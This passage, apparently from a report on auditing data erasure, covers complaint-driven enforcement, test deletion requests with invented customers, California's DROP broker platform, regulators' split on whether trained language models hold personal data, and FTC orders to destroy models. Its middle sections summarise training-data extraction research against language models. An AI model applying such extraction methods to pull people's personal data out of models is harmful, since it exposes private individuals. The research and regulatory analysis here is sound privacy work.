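Most authorities start by writing to a company after someone complains, rather than by inspecting it. The Czech authority's usual first step is a letter that points out a possible breach and explains how to fix it. If that doesn't work, it can fine the company and order it to act.

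In Norway, the clothing group Varner received an erasure request on 7 February 2023, and the customer got no reply. On 18 September 2024, the Norwegian authority asked Varner whether it had received the request and what it planned to do about it. Varner answered a month later that it had deleted the customer's data and that the customer was no longer registered with two of its store brands, Volt and Junkyard (Datatilsynet, 2025).

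Authorities can close a case like this without a penalty if the company complies during the investigation. Ireland's authority told the EDPB that most of its erasure complaints ended in an amicable settlement. The customer gets the erasure they wanted, the company avoids a formal finding, and the authority can move on to the rest of a large caseload. Denmark's authority completed 3,536 GDPR complaints in about two years, of which 532 concerned erasure. In most of its erasure complaints, it concluded that the company or public body was entitled to keep the data.

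But a settlement can rest only on the company's statement that it has deleted the data. The company may have deleted the data from its customer database but left it in backups, with the mailing contractor or in a copy that the analytics team made. The customer can't check, and usually no longer has a reason to try. The authority also can't learn from a settlement whether the company ignored one request or hundreds.

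Complaints also give a skewed picture of what goes wrong. One authority told the EDPB that most of the complaints it received were about delays and refusals, which people notice. Someone who gets an email confirming deletion has no reason to suspect that their data survives in a forgotten database table. The same would be true if it survived in a model.

When authorities issue fines after complaints, they tend to punish failures they can prove from correspondence. Datatilsynet (2023) fined the gym chain SATS NOK 10 million for several breaches, including failing to act promptly on three erasure requests. The Dutch authority fined a recruitment company €6,000 for ignoring requests and having no method for handling them. In both cases, the dates on the letters would have been strong evidence, with no need to search a database.

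The authorities have no second round on erasure planned for 2026, when the EDPB's chosen topic is transparency. Some controllers test themselves by sending their own staff fake erasure requests, which the EDPB lists as a good practice. Outsiders can run much the same test with real requests.

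## What do outsiders find when they send real deletion requests?

Researchers who pose as ordinary customers can see how a company treats a deletion request when it doesn't know anyone is checking. They have caught many companies keeping data they should have deleted, but have had much less success confirming that a company did delete something.

### Trying to get back into a deleted account

In 2014, before the GDPR, the German researchers Herrmann and Lindemann tested 150 smartphone apps and 120 websites that were popular in Germany (*Obtaining personal data and asking for erasure*, 2016). All of the websites and 56 of the apps let users create an account. For each one, they invented a customer with a German name, a birth date and a separate email address.

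Some weeks later, they asked for deletion. With the apps, they first looked for a way to delete the account themselves. If they found none, they sent an informal email. If that didn't work within a week, they sent a second email that cited German data protection law and threatened to notify the authority.

They then checked by trying to log in with the old password, reset the password, and register again with the same details. A reset would work only if the company had disabled the account instead of deleting it. If the company refused the new registration, it had kept some record of the customer, though it may have had a lawful reason.

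Of the 56 app accounts, 57% passed these checks after both requests. The legal threat in the second request made little difference, since 54% had already passed after the first. Another 23% of the vendors never responded. In five cases the researchers revived a "deleted" account, and the vendors declined to complete the deletion even when told about it. The websites deleted 52% of the accounts. For a further 18%, they said they had to keep the data for tax or similar reasons and promised to block it.

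Being able to log back in after a deletion request proves that some data survived, but a failed login doesn't prove that everything was erased, because a company could delete the password and keep the rest. Herrmann and Lindemann acknowledged that they could look only for signs of incomplete deletion. They suggested that a future study ask companies after the deletion what data the companies still held.

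### Asking the company what it kept

Rupp, Syrmoudis and Grossklags (2022), in *Leave No Data Behind*, sent deletion requests to 90 popular online services, 56 of them German. In December 2019 they opened accounts for a fictional person. For six weeks they used the accounts as a customer would, streaming music, making wishlists, posting comments and signing up for newsletters. They also exchanged private messages with a second account.

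In March 2020, researchers asked 90 services to delete all of their data. They could use a delete button or similar option at 62 services and wrote to the other 28. Of the 90 services, 85 processed the request, and 83 of those confirmed the deletion.

The researchers then looked for leftovers:

- At 33 services they could check public profiles, posts or private messages from outside. Nine of these had left personal data visible.
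- They had been able to sign up for newsletters or promotional emails at 67 services. Twelve kept sending them.
- In November 2020 they sent all 90 services an access request, which the GDPR entitles people to make for a copy of their data. Of the 78 that replied, 58 said they had none and 14 sent some. One sent the fictional person's searches, wishlist and viewed products, along with a list of advertisers whose ads the person had clicked.

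Altogether, 24 of the 90 services (27%) had not fully deleted or anonymised the data.

These figures also give a rough idea of how well access requests work as a check on deletion. Visible posts and unwanted newsletters had already exposed 19 of the 24 failures, but only nine of those 19 services sent back any personal data in November. Some of the other ten may have deleted the data by then, but two that had kept sending newsletters replied that they held no data for the address, so a reply of "no data" is weak evidence that a company kept none. A reply that contains data is good evidence that the company kept it, and the access requests uncovered five failures that the researchers had not seen from outside.

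The company may be making an honest mistake. If its staff forget a newsletter database when they delete a customer's data, they will probably forget it again when they answer an access request. One service told Rupp and colleagues that its main and newsletter databases had fallen out of sync. Another service's website had displayed "account successfully deleted" although the deletion had never started. If Hanneke Vos had seen that message, she would have had good reason to believe it.

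### Deleting a man who never existed

Data brokers are harder to test. They collect and sell data about people they have no direct relationship with, so there is usually no account to log back into. In *Consumer Beware! Exploring Data Brokers' CCPA Compliance* (2025), van Kempen, Bagayatkar and colleagues avoided deletion requests because a broker could claim to have deleted data without offering any proof. Instead, one of the researchers used their own identity to ask 454 brokers registered in California for a copy of the data each broker held about them.

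Of those brokers, 195 (43%) never answered, and only 22 supplied any data. One that didn't answer had included the researcher's current address among the options in an identity quiz, so it clearly had data to disclose. The researchers had no such evidence about most of the brokers that claimed to hold nothing.

A follow-up study, *Let My Data Go* (van Kempen, Tsudik and colleagues, 2026), did test deletion. Between October and December 2025, the team sent requests to 322 registered brokers on behalf of an invented man. They had to leave out 85 others that demanded information they could not or would not invent, such as a Social Security number, and 45 that gave no contact details for deletion requests.

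California law requires brokers to report the outcome of a deletion request, but only 97 of the 322 brokers (30%) did. The true rate of non-compliance may be lower than this suggests, because some brokers may treat the confirmation page on their web form as the report. A page announcing the deletion could be enough to comply if the broker deletes the data immediately, but a customer can't tell whether it has.

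The man was invented, so a broker should have replied that it had found no data. About eight brokers replied that they had deleted his data. They may have meant, for example, that they had deleted the details in the request itself, but a real customer would have received the same reassuring message. Three brokers began sending marketing emails to the study's invented people, using contact details that the researchers had supplied only for the privacy requests. Another confirmed deletion and attached a sample of its records that included information about real people.

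Requests on behalf of an invented person are therefore a good test of whether a broker's confirmation means anything, but not of whether the broker deletes real data, as Van Kempen and colleagues acknowledge. Some brokers may also have ignored the requests because they suspected the person was invented.

### Planting a record

To test deletion itself, the tester has to know that the company held the data. The simplest way to be sure is to supply the data, as both German studies did. The tester invents a customer with a distinctive name and a new email address, uses the account for a while, asks for erasure, and watches for any sign that the company still has the customer's data.

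This is more useful if the tester gives each company a separate address. If a stranger writes to an address that only one shop had, that shop has probably passed it on or leaked it. Herrmann and Lindemann set up their invented customers this way. Rupp and colleagues spread almost all of their 90 services over four addresses, so if an unknown company had emailed them, they could not have told where it got the address.

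Of the 90 services, 25 had a waiting period of 7 to 90 days after the request. A tester who checks too early will report a failure while the company is still following its normal procedure. Nineteen services also said that the customer could cancel the deletion during this period, for example by logging in. The login check in the earlier study could therefore undo the deletion it was supposed to test.

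An email that arrives months after a deletion request is strong evidence that the address survived somewhere. If no email arrives, that is only weak evidence of deletion, because the company may still have the address in a backup or a table that nobody uses for marketing.

Planting records with brokers takes more work because brokers don't usually collect data directly from people. A tester would have to place the invented customer with a business that sells data to brokers, then confirm that the record had arrived before asking anyone to delete it. Van Kempen and colleagues propose using real people and following each deletion request with an access request, but the result again depends on the broker's own answer.

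A test with one planted customer is also weak evidence about any one company. A company that mishandles one request in ten would pass a single test 90% of the time. The studies are better for estimating how common failures are among the companies they tested than for showing that any one of them handles requests reliably.

A data protection authority could do better by planting several dozen customers with one company, requesting their erasure, and then using its inspection powers to search the company's databases and backups for them. The inspectors would know exactly what to look for and would not have to rely on the company's description of its own systems, though they could still miss a system that nobody mentioned. Researchers who test AI models similarly plant text in training data so that they know what to look for.

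### Comparing a test with a questionnaire

Rupp and colleagues also sent a questionnaire to the data protection officers of the same 90 services. Of the 56 that replied, 31 mainly referred the researchers to their privacy policy. That left 25 usable replies, several of which answered only some of the questions.

The researchers asked services in the questionnaire whether pressing a delete button has the same effect as a formal legal request. Of the 15 that answered, 12 said it did and three said it didn't. In the test, however, services failed to delete everything after 19 of 62 button requests (31%), compared with 5 of 28 written ones (18%). Chance could easily explain this gap, because the sample was small and the researchers tried only one method at each service. Still, the questionnaire answers alone would not have revealed how often button requests left data behind.

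The questionnaire could also make companies look worse than they were. No service mentioned deleting public posts, although the researchers found that 12 had done so.

Test requests are more informative than questionnaires when companies don't reply, because ignoring a deletion request is itself a problem. Most companies ignored the EDPB's questionnaire, which only reduced the survey's sample. Test requests also go to whoever handles ordinary customers, while a lawyer may well answer a questionnaire.

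Test requests can also reveal that companies delete data too easily. Herrmann and Lindemann found that some app vendors deleted accounts immediately without checking who had sent the email, so a stranger with a forged sender address could have erased someone else's account. Only 41% of the services in the later study asked for extra proof of identity. An auditor who counted only completed deletions would record these unchecked deletions as successes.

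Questions are still the better way to learn about things a customer can't see, such as backups, outside contractors and the reasons for keeping data. They seem to work best after a test has found something. The services explained the database fault and the failed deletion to Rupp and colleagues only after the access requests had turned up leftover data.

### California's single request

A researcher spent about 25 hours sending 322 deletion requests. California residents can now reach every registered data broker with one form, through the state's Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP). The Delete Act of 2023 authorised the platform and requires brokers to register each year with CalPrivacy, the state's privacy agency. Residents could use DROP from 1 January 2026, and brokers had to start processing the requests on 1 August.

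The Act also covers more data than California's general right to delete. A broker must delete data from any source, including its own inferences about the person, unless an exemption applies (Gueorguieva, King and colleagues, 2026, *Privacy Without Remedy*).

CalPrivacy's *DROP Data Broker Deletions, How Do They Work?* (2026) explains that the DROP platform hashes a person's email address, phone number and other details. Brokers download the hashes, hash their own records in the same way and look for matches. When a broker finds a match, it must delete all of that person's data except what the law allows it to keep. If the broker later collects the deleted data again, it must delete that too.

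For each request, the broker then reports that it deleted the record, that an exemption applies, or that it found no record. If the details match several people, it reports that it has stopped selling the data but may still hold it. Until the broker has processed the request, the request's status is "pending".

A status of "record not found" can be truthful and still mislead, because the broker may hold the person's data under different details. A hash matches only if the original details are identical once the broker has put them in the standard format. If a broker has only someone's old email address and the person enters a new one, the broker will find no match.

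By early October 2026, two months after the system began processing requests, more than 550,000 people had signed up, according to CalPrivacy's *DROP FAQ* (2026). Of these, 99% had data deleted by at least one broker, and 70% by 100 or more. These figures come from the brokers' own reports, and the case of the invented man showed that some brokers report deleting data that never existed. The figures also don't show how many of the more than 650 registered brokers held data on each person and failed to find it.

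CalPrivacy's *Accuracy of Data Broker Registration Information* (2026) warns that the agency's enforcement staff have seen brokers give false or incorrect details when registering. The agency's own system also introduced errors. Gueorguieva and colleagues found that when a broker left out the number of requests it had received, the system entered a zero, so people using the registry could not distinguish a broker that had received no requests from one that had not reported any figures.

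### The first fines

The 2026 fines with published grounds mostly concern registration, which is easier to check than deletion. SalesIntel, a Virginia broker, agreed to pay $36,400 for registering late, equal to 182 days at the Act's rate of $200 a day, and promised to honour platform requests, according to Law360's *Calif. Privacy Agency Keeps Regulatory Heat On Data Brokers*. CalPrivacy also penalised Cybba for failing to register on time. It penalised LocateSmarter for registering late and for allegedly demanding the last four digits of people's Social Security numbers before they could opt out of the sale of their data, according to Governor Gavin Newsom's office in *California takes historic action against data brokers* (2026).

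CalPrivacy's *Board decisions* dates these three orders to August 2026. Brokers had 45 days from 1 August to process their first batch of requests, according to CalPrivacy's *Delete Request and Opt-Out Platform (DROP)*, so none of the orders could have been a penalty for missing that deadline.

The fines for ignoring requests could be far larger. Mondaq's *Is Your Business a Data Broker?* puts the penalty at $200 per request per day. At that rate, a broker that failed to process 550,000 requests would in theory owe $110 million for each day of delay. CalPrivacy should be able to catch a broker that never downloads the requests, because the agency runs the platform. A broker that downloads them, reports "deleted" and keeps the data would be much harder to catch. The agency told its board it would review what brokers had done in the first 90 days, according to Manatt's *California's First-of-Its-Kind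 Data Deletion Platform Goes Live* (2026).

The platform doesn't reach brokers that fail to register. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Why Are Hundreds of Data Brokers not Registering with States?* combines five state registries into a list of more than 750 brokers and identifies gaps in their registrations across states.

### What an auditor will examine

From 1 January 2028, data brokers must have an independent auditor check their compliance with the Delete Act every three years. Accounts differ on who will see the results. Gueorguieva and colleagues write that brokers must give them to CalPrivacy on request, while Mondaq lists 1 January 2029 as the deadline for submitting the first results.

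The auditor's job follows from the duties that JD Supra's *California’s Deletion Request and Opt-Out Platform (DROP) is Live* lists for brokers. Brokers must retrieve requests at least every 45 days and act on them within 90 days. If they can't resolve a request, they must at least stop selling the data. They must also report the outcomes and keep a suppression list, which stops them from collecting or reselling a deleted person's data again.

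An auditor can check the deadlines from download logs and timestamps. To check the outcomes, the auditor has to search the broker's systems for a sample of people whose data the broker reported deleting. The auditor should also sample the "record not found" cases, where a badly formatted phone number could have hidden a match. Because the platform provides only hashes, the auditor would need volunteers willing to share their real details, or planted records. CalPrivacy would probably have to help plant the records, because the platform accepts only people whose California residency the state has verified.

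The auditor could test the suppression list by adding a record for someone whose data was deleted to a file of newly purchased data, then checking whether the broker's software blocks it. Finding the person's hashed email address on the list itself would not count as a failure to delete.

When brokers register, they must also declare whether they shared data with developers of generative AI, or sold it to them, in the past year. An auditor could use this declaration to ask which records a developer received before the broker deleted its own copy. Searching the broker's database would not reveal whether the developer had already trained a model on those records.

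## Does a trained model hold personal data that must be erased?

The duty of erasure applies to a model trained on a broker's records only if the model itself contains personal data. If it doesn't, the developer must delete the training files and deal with what its chatbot produces, but can leave the model's parameters unchanged. Regulators disagree about whether models contain personal data, largely because some look at how a model stores information and others at what people can extract from it.

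### Hamburg's answer: there is nothing to erase

*Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), a discussion paper by the data protection authority of Hamburg, Germany (HmbBfDI), makes the clearest argument that models hold no personal data. Before a language model processes text, software cuts it into tokens, fragments that are usually shorter than a word, and gives each one a number. In the paper's example, the name "Mia Müller" becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", none of which reveals anything about Mia Müller. The model's parameters record how fragments tend to follow one another. If they record that "ller" often follows "Mü", they capture a pattern in the German language rather than information about her.

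Personal data must "relate" to a person, and the CJEU has found that link in data such as IP addresses, exam answers and vehicle identification numbers, which point to a particular person or to something they own. The HmbBfDI decided that tokens and the relations between them do not point to a person or their property in this way, and concluded that "no personal data is stored in LLMs" (large language models).

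On this view, Hanneke Vos can have her post erased from the training set and object to what a chatbot produces about her, but she cannot ask anyone to change the model. Data protection law also doesn't apply to storing a model on a company's server, and the company can use the model even if the developer trained it unlawfully.

The argument about tokens would also imply that a written letter about Mia Müller contains no personal data, since single characters reveal nothing about her. The letter reveals something about her because of the order of its characters. If a model retains that order anywhere, it does so in the relations between tokens. A model that completes "Mü" with "ller" may have learnt only German spelling, but spelling can't explain a model that continues "Hanneke Vos, Deventer" with her question about the rowing machine, word for word.

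The authority also rejects the comparison with encrypted files, because no key could restore the whole training set from the parameters. That is true, but an erasure request concerns one person's data, so it doesn't matter to Hanneke whether the rest of the training set can be recovered.

The HmbBfDI's second argument, for discounting experiments in which researchers made models reproduce training data, is better. Output can match a training text by coincidence, and confirming a match requires access to the training set, which outsiders rarely have. Under CJEU case law, a way of identifying someone doesn't count if it is illegal or takes disproportionate effort, and the authority thought both might be true of these attacks. It mentions a 2023 experiment whose queries cost only $200, but objects that this figure leaves out the expertise, the time and the comparison with nine terabytes of text.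 These are reasonable points about how difficult an attack was in 2024, but they can't support a conclusion about every language model, since attacks get easier and some developers publish their training data.

Denmark's authority had taken a similar view in 2023, likening a model to a statistical report. Hamburg's authority may since have abandoned its position. Pesch (2025) reports, citing two independent sources, that it did so explicitly at a court hearing in Cologne about Meta's AI training. In July 2025, Germany's federal authority, the BfDI (2025), opened a consultation by stating that language models can reproduce personal information from their training data verbatim.

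### How much text comes back out

The most detailed public measurements are of books, since researchers have the exact text to compare with the model's output. Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested models whose parameters anyone can download. They divided books into overlapping passages of 100 tokens, gave the model the first 50 tokens of each, and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. That probability is the product of the probabilities of those 50 tokens, p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀, so they could calculate it without waiting for the model to generate the passage.

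This is a demanding test. A model that gives each correct token a 90% chance would produce the whole 50-token continuation with a probability of 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. To reach 50%, it has to average 98.6% per token. Fluency in English isn't enough to achieve that, so a high score is good evidence that the model memorised the passage.

Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta released in 2024, had at least a 50% chance of reproducing passages that cover about 42% of the first Harry Potter book. For Meta's earlier Llama 1 65B, which is nearly as large, such passages covered 4.4% of the book. For *Sandman Slim*, a much less famous novel, the figure for Llama 3.1 70B was 0.13%. In a later experiment, Cooper and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B just the opening line of Harry Potter and got nearly the entire book back. Yet the largest models had not memorised most of the books in the study.

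These results contradict Hamburg's general claim that training removes the concrete content of a text. They also contradict the opposite claim, that a model is a compressed copy of all its training data.

The testing method matters as much as the numbers. Suppose a model produces Hanneke's post once in every 1,000 attempts, on average. Someone who tries 100 times has a 9.5% chance of seeing it, and would need about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance. Someone with access to the model's probabilities can calculate the one-in-1,000 rate directly.

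Findings about books may not hold for forum posts, and nobody has published a comparable count for ordinary people's data in the newest commercial models. But the $200 experiment that Hamburg's data protection authority discounted recovered more than 10,000 passages of training text from the 2023 version of ChatGPT, some of which contained real people's contact details.

### Why some people's data stays

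Repetition is the main reason, and its effect grows much faster than the number of copies. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, found that models generated a sequence about 1,000 times as often if it appeared ten times in the training data as if it appeared once. Text from Harry Potter appears many times on the web, in quotations as well as pirated copies.

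The Swiss law firm VISCHER (2024) took a middle position. It argued that a model contains only the few pieces of personal data that it memorised because they occurred often in the training data, and that retrieving them requires the right prompt. Whether anyone is reasonably likely to use such a prompt depends on the application.

Models sometimes memorise even rare text. General patterns are often enough to predict an ordinary sentence, but a model must memorise a phone number to predict it. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2021) got GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to reproduce names, phone numbers and email addresses that each came from a single document. Larger models tend to memorise more than smaller ones trained on the same data.

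A local politician whose biography appears on 500 sites is therefore much more exposed than Hanneke, who posted once. Hanneke becomes more exposed if a dozen other sites copied the forum and the developer did not remove the duplicates. Longer and more exact prompts also tend to bring out more, so a neighbour who remembers how her post began could retrieve text that a stranger who knows only her name would not.

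A model's average memorisation rate is a poor guide to whether it has memorised any one person's data. If a developer reports that its model memorised 0.1% of a billion documents, that is still a million documents, and they will not be a random sample.

### Two courts on whether parameters contain a copy

Copyright judges have faced a similar problem, and in November 2025 two courts reached opposite results a week apart.

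In *GEMA v OpenAI*, a regional court in Munich ruled on the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, had shown that simple prompts made ChatGPT produce them. The court rejected OpenAI's argument that its models store no particular text and only reflect what they learnt from the training set as a whole. It held that the lyrics were too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence, and that memorising them in the parameters was itself a reproduction under copyright law, even though the parameters represent them as probabilities. On that reasoning, Hamburg's argument about tokens fails. The judgment was open to appeal when delivered.

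In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the High Court in London considered Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images. Getty had dropped its claim about the training because it lacked evidence that the training took place in the UK. It still argued that the model was an "infringing copy" of its photographs and that Stability had imported it into the UK. The judge accepted that something intangible could be an infringing copy, but found that this model wasn't one because it did not store the photographs and never had. The High Court later gave Getty permission to appeal on this point.

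The two rulings conflict less than they seem to. The Munich court had evidence of outputs containing the lyrics, whereas Getty's argument did not depend on the model reproducing particular photographs. Both rulings are compatible with Cooper and colleagues' finding that some models have memorised some works.

Neither settles whether a model holds personal data. Copyright protects how something is expressed, while data protection covers the information in any wording. If a model outputs that Hanneke Vos has a slipped disc without copying the wording of her post, it has still disclosed her health data. A ruling that a model contains no copies would therefore not show that it contains no personal data.

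### The EDPB's answer: the developer has to show it

Ireland's authority, which supervises many of the largest technology companies, asked the EDPB for a common position in September 2024. The EDPB replied that December in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). It found that personal data can remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, and that information can relate to a person even when it is encoded in a form nobody can read directly. Authorities should therefore judge each model separately.

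A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting personal data directly from it, including by probabilistic methods, is "insignificant" for any person in the training data. The likelihood of obtaining that person's data through queries, deliberately or by accident, must also be insignificant. The assessment covers all means the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. Slides from the EDPB (2025) paraphrase the standard as "very unlikely", and neither version sets a numerical threshold.

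Some models are clearly not anonymous. The EDPB's examples are a model fine-tuned to imitate one person's voice and a model designed to use its training data to answer questions about particular people.

For other models, an authority starts with the developer's documentation. It should look at how the developer chose and filtered its sources, whether its training methods limit memorisation, and who tested the model, when, and with what results. The EDPB warns that passing a test against a known attack is evidence of resistance only to that attack. If the authority cannot confirm that the developer took effective measures, it can find a breach of the duty to demonstrate compliance, much as the Danish authority did with Danske Bank's 400 systems. An authority may expect less testing of a model that only a company's staff can use than of one that anyone can download.

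The test is demanding because it protects every person in the training data. If the data covers 100 million people and each has a one-in-a-million chance of having extractable personal data, about 100 of them would have data that could be extracted, and the model would not be anonymous. Famous people make the test harder to pass. Francis, Do and Gray point out in *Do LLMs Contain Personal Information?* that a chatbot should be able to give Tom Cruise's birthday. If that answer comes from the parameters, it is hard to see how a general-purpose model trained on the open web could pass.

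But a model that fails the opinion's test because of Tom Cruise's data may hold nothing about Hanneke. The test is for whether the GDPR applies to a model, and the opinion leaves open how to establish that a particular person's data is in it.

Developers have a strong reason to claim that their models are anonymous. According to the EDPB, if a developer trained a model unlawfully but then made it truly anonymous, the earlier breach should not affect the model's later use. If the model still contains personal data, the breach's effect on later use depends on the case. Hamburg's position would have spared developers the risk that unlawful training affects later use.

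### The law since 2025

In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the CJEU held that the same data can be personal for one holder and anonymous for another, depending on who can identify the people concerned. The case concerned coded comments that an EU banking agency had passed to a consultancy. The EDPB applies the ruling in its July 2026 draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation*. The public could comment on the draft until 30 October, according to the law firm SKW Schwarz.

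This could mean that a model holds personal data for its developer but not for the businesses that license it. A developer that still has the training files can check whether an output about Hanneke is real, but the shop that licenses the model usually can't. The shop might argue that the model is anonymous in its hands, though that argument is weaker if the shop's customers can recognise her.

The draft weakens Hamburg's case for ignoring extraction attacks. The EDPB says that illegal methods count if there is evidence of a concrete risk that people will use them anyway. It also says that most documented techniques need few resources. However, one of the draft's examples helps developers. If an analyst infers employees' salaries but gets only one right and cannot tell which, the technique doesn't count as effective. A user who cannot distinguish memorized data from false details generated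 by a model is in a similar position.

The draft also contains a test that an auditor could use. The test applies the same process, A, to the original data, D, and to D′, the same data without one man's records. For an AI developer, the results, A(D) and A(D′), would be two trained models. If both allow the same conclusion about the man, the conclusion comes from general patterns. If only A(D) allows it, it comes from his data. A model trained without Hanneke's post might still predict that a Dutch woman owns a bicycle, but it would have no basis for linking Hanneke's name to a slipped disc.

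This comparison requires training a large model twice, which few developers would do for one request. If the comparison is impossible, for example because the original data no longer exists, the EDPB lets the developer show instead that the conclusion could have come from general knowledge.

On the same day, the EDPB adopted *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), also in draft. The board acknowledges that with current technology "personal data cannot be easily deleted from a model", and counts this effect on individuals against a developer that relies on its legitimate interests. Hanneke's post contains health data, which has extra protection. The board expects a developer that has collected such data by accident to delete it from the training set once identified, test the model against extraction, and filter its output, and to consider unlearning "in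 the longer term". The order of these steps suggests that the board does not expect most developers to remove data from the parameters yet.

The European Commission's proposed Digital Omnibus would rewrite the statutory definition of personal data to match *EDPS v SRB*. According to the National Law Review, the EDPB and the EDPS expressed strong concern about this in February 2026. The member states' October position keeps the existing wording. If the change were adopted, it would probably help companies that license models more than the developers that hold the training data.

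The UK's ICO published expectations for developers of generative AI on 8 October 2026, covering models and personal data as one of five topics. In *Mind the gap*, Jameson finds that the expectations broadly align with the EU's guidance but differ in practical detail and in the documentation they require.

### Holding the data without having to erase it

Even if the model is found to contain Hanneke's data, she may not get it removed. The French authority, the CNIL, accepts that models can contain personal data but gives developers considerable room to refuse erasure requests. Under its guidance, quoted by Grasshoff and colleagues, a developer that receives a request has to examine the model itself, not just the training files. But the CNIL also thinks that developers generally cannot identify a particular person within a model today, and it lets them demonstrate this in their reply. It notes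 that retraining is very expensive and concludes: "The request for erasure may in principle be rejected."

Juliussen and colleagues read the same law differently. They argue that Article 17 entitles a person to full retraining because no other method comes with a theoretical guarantee. An EDPB task force on ChatGPT stated in 2024 that developers cannot use technical impossibility to justify breaking the GDPR.

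The CNIL's position leads to much the same result for Hanneke as Hamburg's, because the parameters stay unchanged under both. But the reasons differ, and the difference matters later. If a refusal is based on cost, an authority can ask for the figures, and the refusal loses its force once a cheaper method works. A cheaper method makes no difference if the refusal is based on the model containing no personal data.

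### California looks at what comes out

California largely avoided the dispute about parameters. Under the California Legislature's *AB-1008 California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018* (2024), personal information can exist in "artificial intelligence systems that are capable of outputting personal information". The law lists these systems, along with compressed and encrypted files, as "abstract digital formats".

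An earlier version of the bill referred to "the model weights of artificial neural networks", according to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee. Weights are parameters, so that wording would have answered the question directly. The final text refers to systems, which it doesn't define and which could include the filters and the user interface as well as the model. An industry coalition including the technology trade association CCIA (2024) asked the governor to veto the bill, calling the new wording "inaccurate and misleading". The state's privacy agency thought the bill changed little, and Mahoney (2024), in *Legislative Update and Possible Authorization for CPPA's Positions on Pending Legislation*, told the agency's board that the bill underscored existing law.

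The bill's sponsor, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, had no doubt that models store private data and found it "fascinating" that anyone would disagree, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Personal Info in AI Models Threatens Split in US, EU Approach*. The legislature's own analysis was more modest. Francis and colleagues report that it suggested a company could comply with a deletion request by filtering the system's inputs and outputs, which would not require changing the model, or by fine-tuning the model, altering its parameters directly or leaving the person's data out of training.

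California's definition also excludes information that a business reasonably believes the person lawfully made available to the general public, and this exclusion could matter more in practice. Under the earlier version, it would not have covered data that companies scraped from websites in bulk, but the final text dropped that limit. A Californian who had written Hanneke's post on an open forum might therefore have no right to have it deleted, even from a model that could reproduce it word for word.

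### What the auditor has to look for

If Hamburg is right, an auditor needs only the methods from earlier sections, which are to search the training files for Hanneke's post and then question the chatbot as a customer would. The California analysis leads to a similar check of the outputs, which a company with a good filter could pass. Francis and colleagues note that a company that blocks someone's data has to keep that data to recognise it, so the auditor would also have to inspect those records.

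The EDPB's position requires more, because the board's opinion is that authorities should consider direct access to the model. The auditor should therefore test with the output filters off and, where possible, read the probabilities the model assigns to the text instead of waiting for the text to appear. The auditor also needs a measurement from before the removal. If the model already gave Hanneke's post no more than an ordinary probability, the same result afterwards doesn't show that the developer did anything.

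Under the CNIL's approach, the auditor may be examining a developer's refusal to erase data. The evidence would then be the developer's attempts to find Hanneke's data in the model, its estimate of the cost of retraining, and its reasons for rejecting cheaper methods.

Whether parameters can hold personal data also determines how many copies an auditor must check. Francis and colleagues observe that if they can, licensing a model carries the same obligations as licensing a large database of personal information. The auditor would then also have to ask about the copy behind the shop's support chatbot. On Hamburg's view, the shop can keep that copy indefinitely, as long as it deals with what the chatbot produces.

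## What have authorities done about data already used to train models?

US regulators have several times ordered companies to destroy entire models built on unlawfully collected data. Destroying a model avoids the dispute about what its parameters contain, because it removes everyone's data whether or not anyone could have found it there. European authorities have more often stopped companies from using data in future and left existing models unchanged. Hanneke Vos wants the developer to remove her post from a model that other people go on using, and neither approach achieves that.

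In each case, the questions are what the company had to destroy, by when, how it had to prove it had done so, and whether anyone else checked.

### Everalbum and the American orders

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, set the example for later cases with its action against Everalbum. The company ran a photo storage app called Ever and used customers' photos to develop face recognition software. According to the FTC, Everalbum also kept users' photos after they had closed their accounts. The two sides settled in January 2021, and the FTC finalized the order on 6 May, according to DisputeSoft's *FTC Orders Everalbum to Destroy Illegally Obtained Facial Recognition Algorithms*.

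The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* gave Everalbum three things to destroy:

- within 30 days, all photos and videos from users who had asked to deactivate their accounts;
- within 90 days, all face embeddings (lists of numbers calculated from a person's face) of users who had not expressly consented to them;
- within 90 days, any model or algorithm developed "in whole or in part" with biometric information from the app's users.

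Everalbum had to confirm each step in a written statement sworn under penalty of perjury. It could keep material that another law or a pending court case required, but it had to describe what it was keeping and why. Within 30 days after that obligation ended, it had to swear that it had destroyed the material.

Everalbum could keep a user's face embedding if the user had consented, but it would have had to destroy any model it had already built with users' photos even if 99 of every 100 users had agreed. Because the order covered models developed "in whole or in part" with the photos, the FTC never had to work out how much a given photo had influenced a model. The same words should also cover a newer model that engineers made by continuing to train an old one, since they developed it partly with the same photos, even if none of those photos appear in its own training files.

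Before it ordered Everalbum to delete its models, the FTC had let Google and YouTube keep the algorithms they had trained, in a settlement over children's data, according to Weil's *FTC Orders Destruction of Algorithms Created from Unlawfully Acquired Data*. In 2019 it ordered Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that exploited Facebook users' data, to destroy its algorithms, but that company was already bankrupt, while Everalbum was still in business. FTC commissioner Rohit Chopra called the Everalbum order "an important course correction". The FTC could not fine Everalbum for a first offence, so losing the models was probably the main penalty.

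A year later the FTC used almost the same wording against WW, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo. Their weight-management app was open to children as young as eight, and the FTC alleged that they had collected children's data without properly notifying parents or getting their consent. The court approved the settlement on 3 March 2022, according to the FTC. *FTC Takes Action Against Company for Collecting Children's Personal Information* (2022), by the law firm Wiley, sets out the terms. The companies paid $1.5 million and had 30 days to destroy the data of children whose parents had not consented. They had 90 days to destroy any models developed with children's data and send the FTC a sworn statement confirming it.

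Wiley's account of the complaint describes how the companies collected and kept the data but mentions no particular model. The companies may have destroyed a sophisticated system for predicting children's eating habits, a formula in a spreadsheet, or nothing. The deletion clause required them to submit a statement to the FTC but not to publish a list of what they had destroyed.

### Rite Aid and its suppliers

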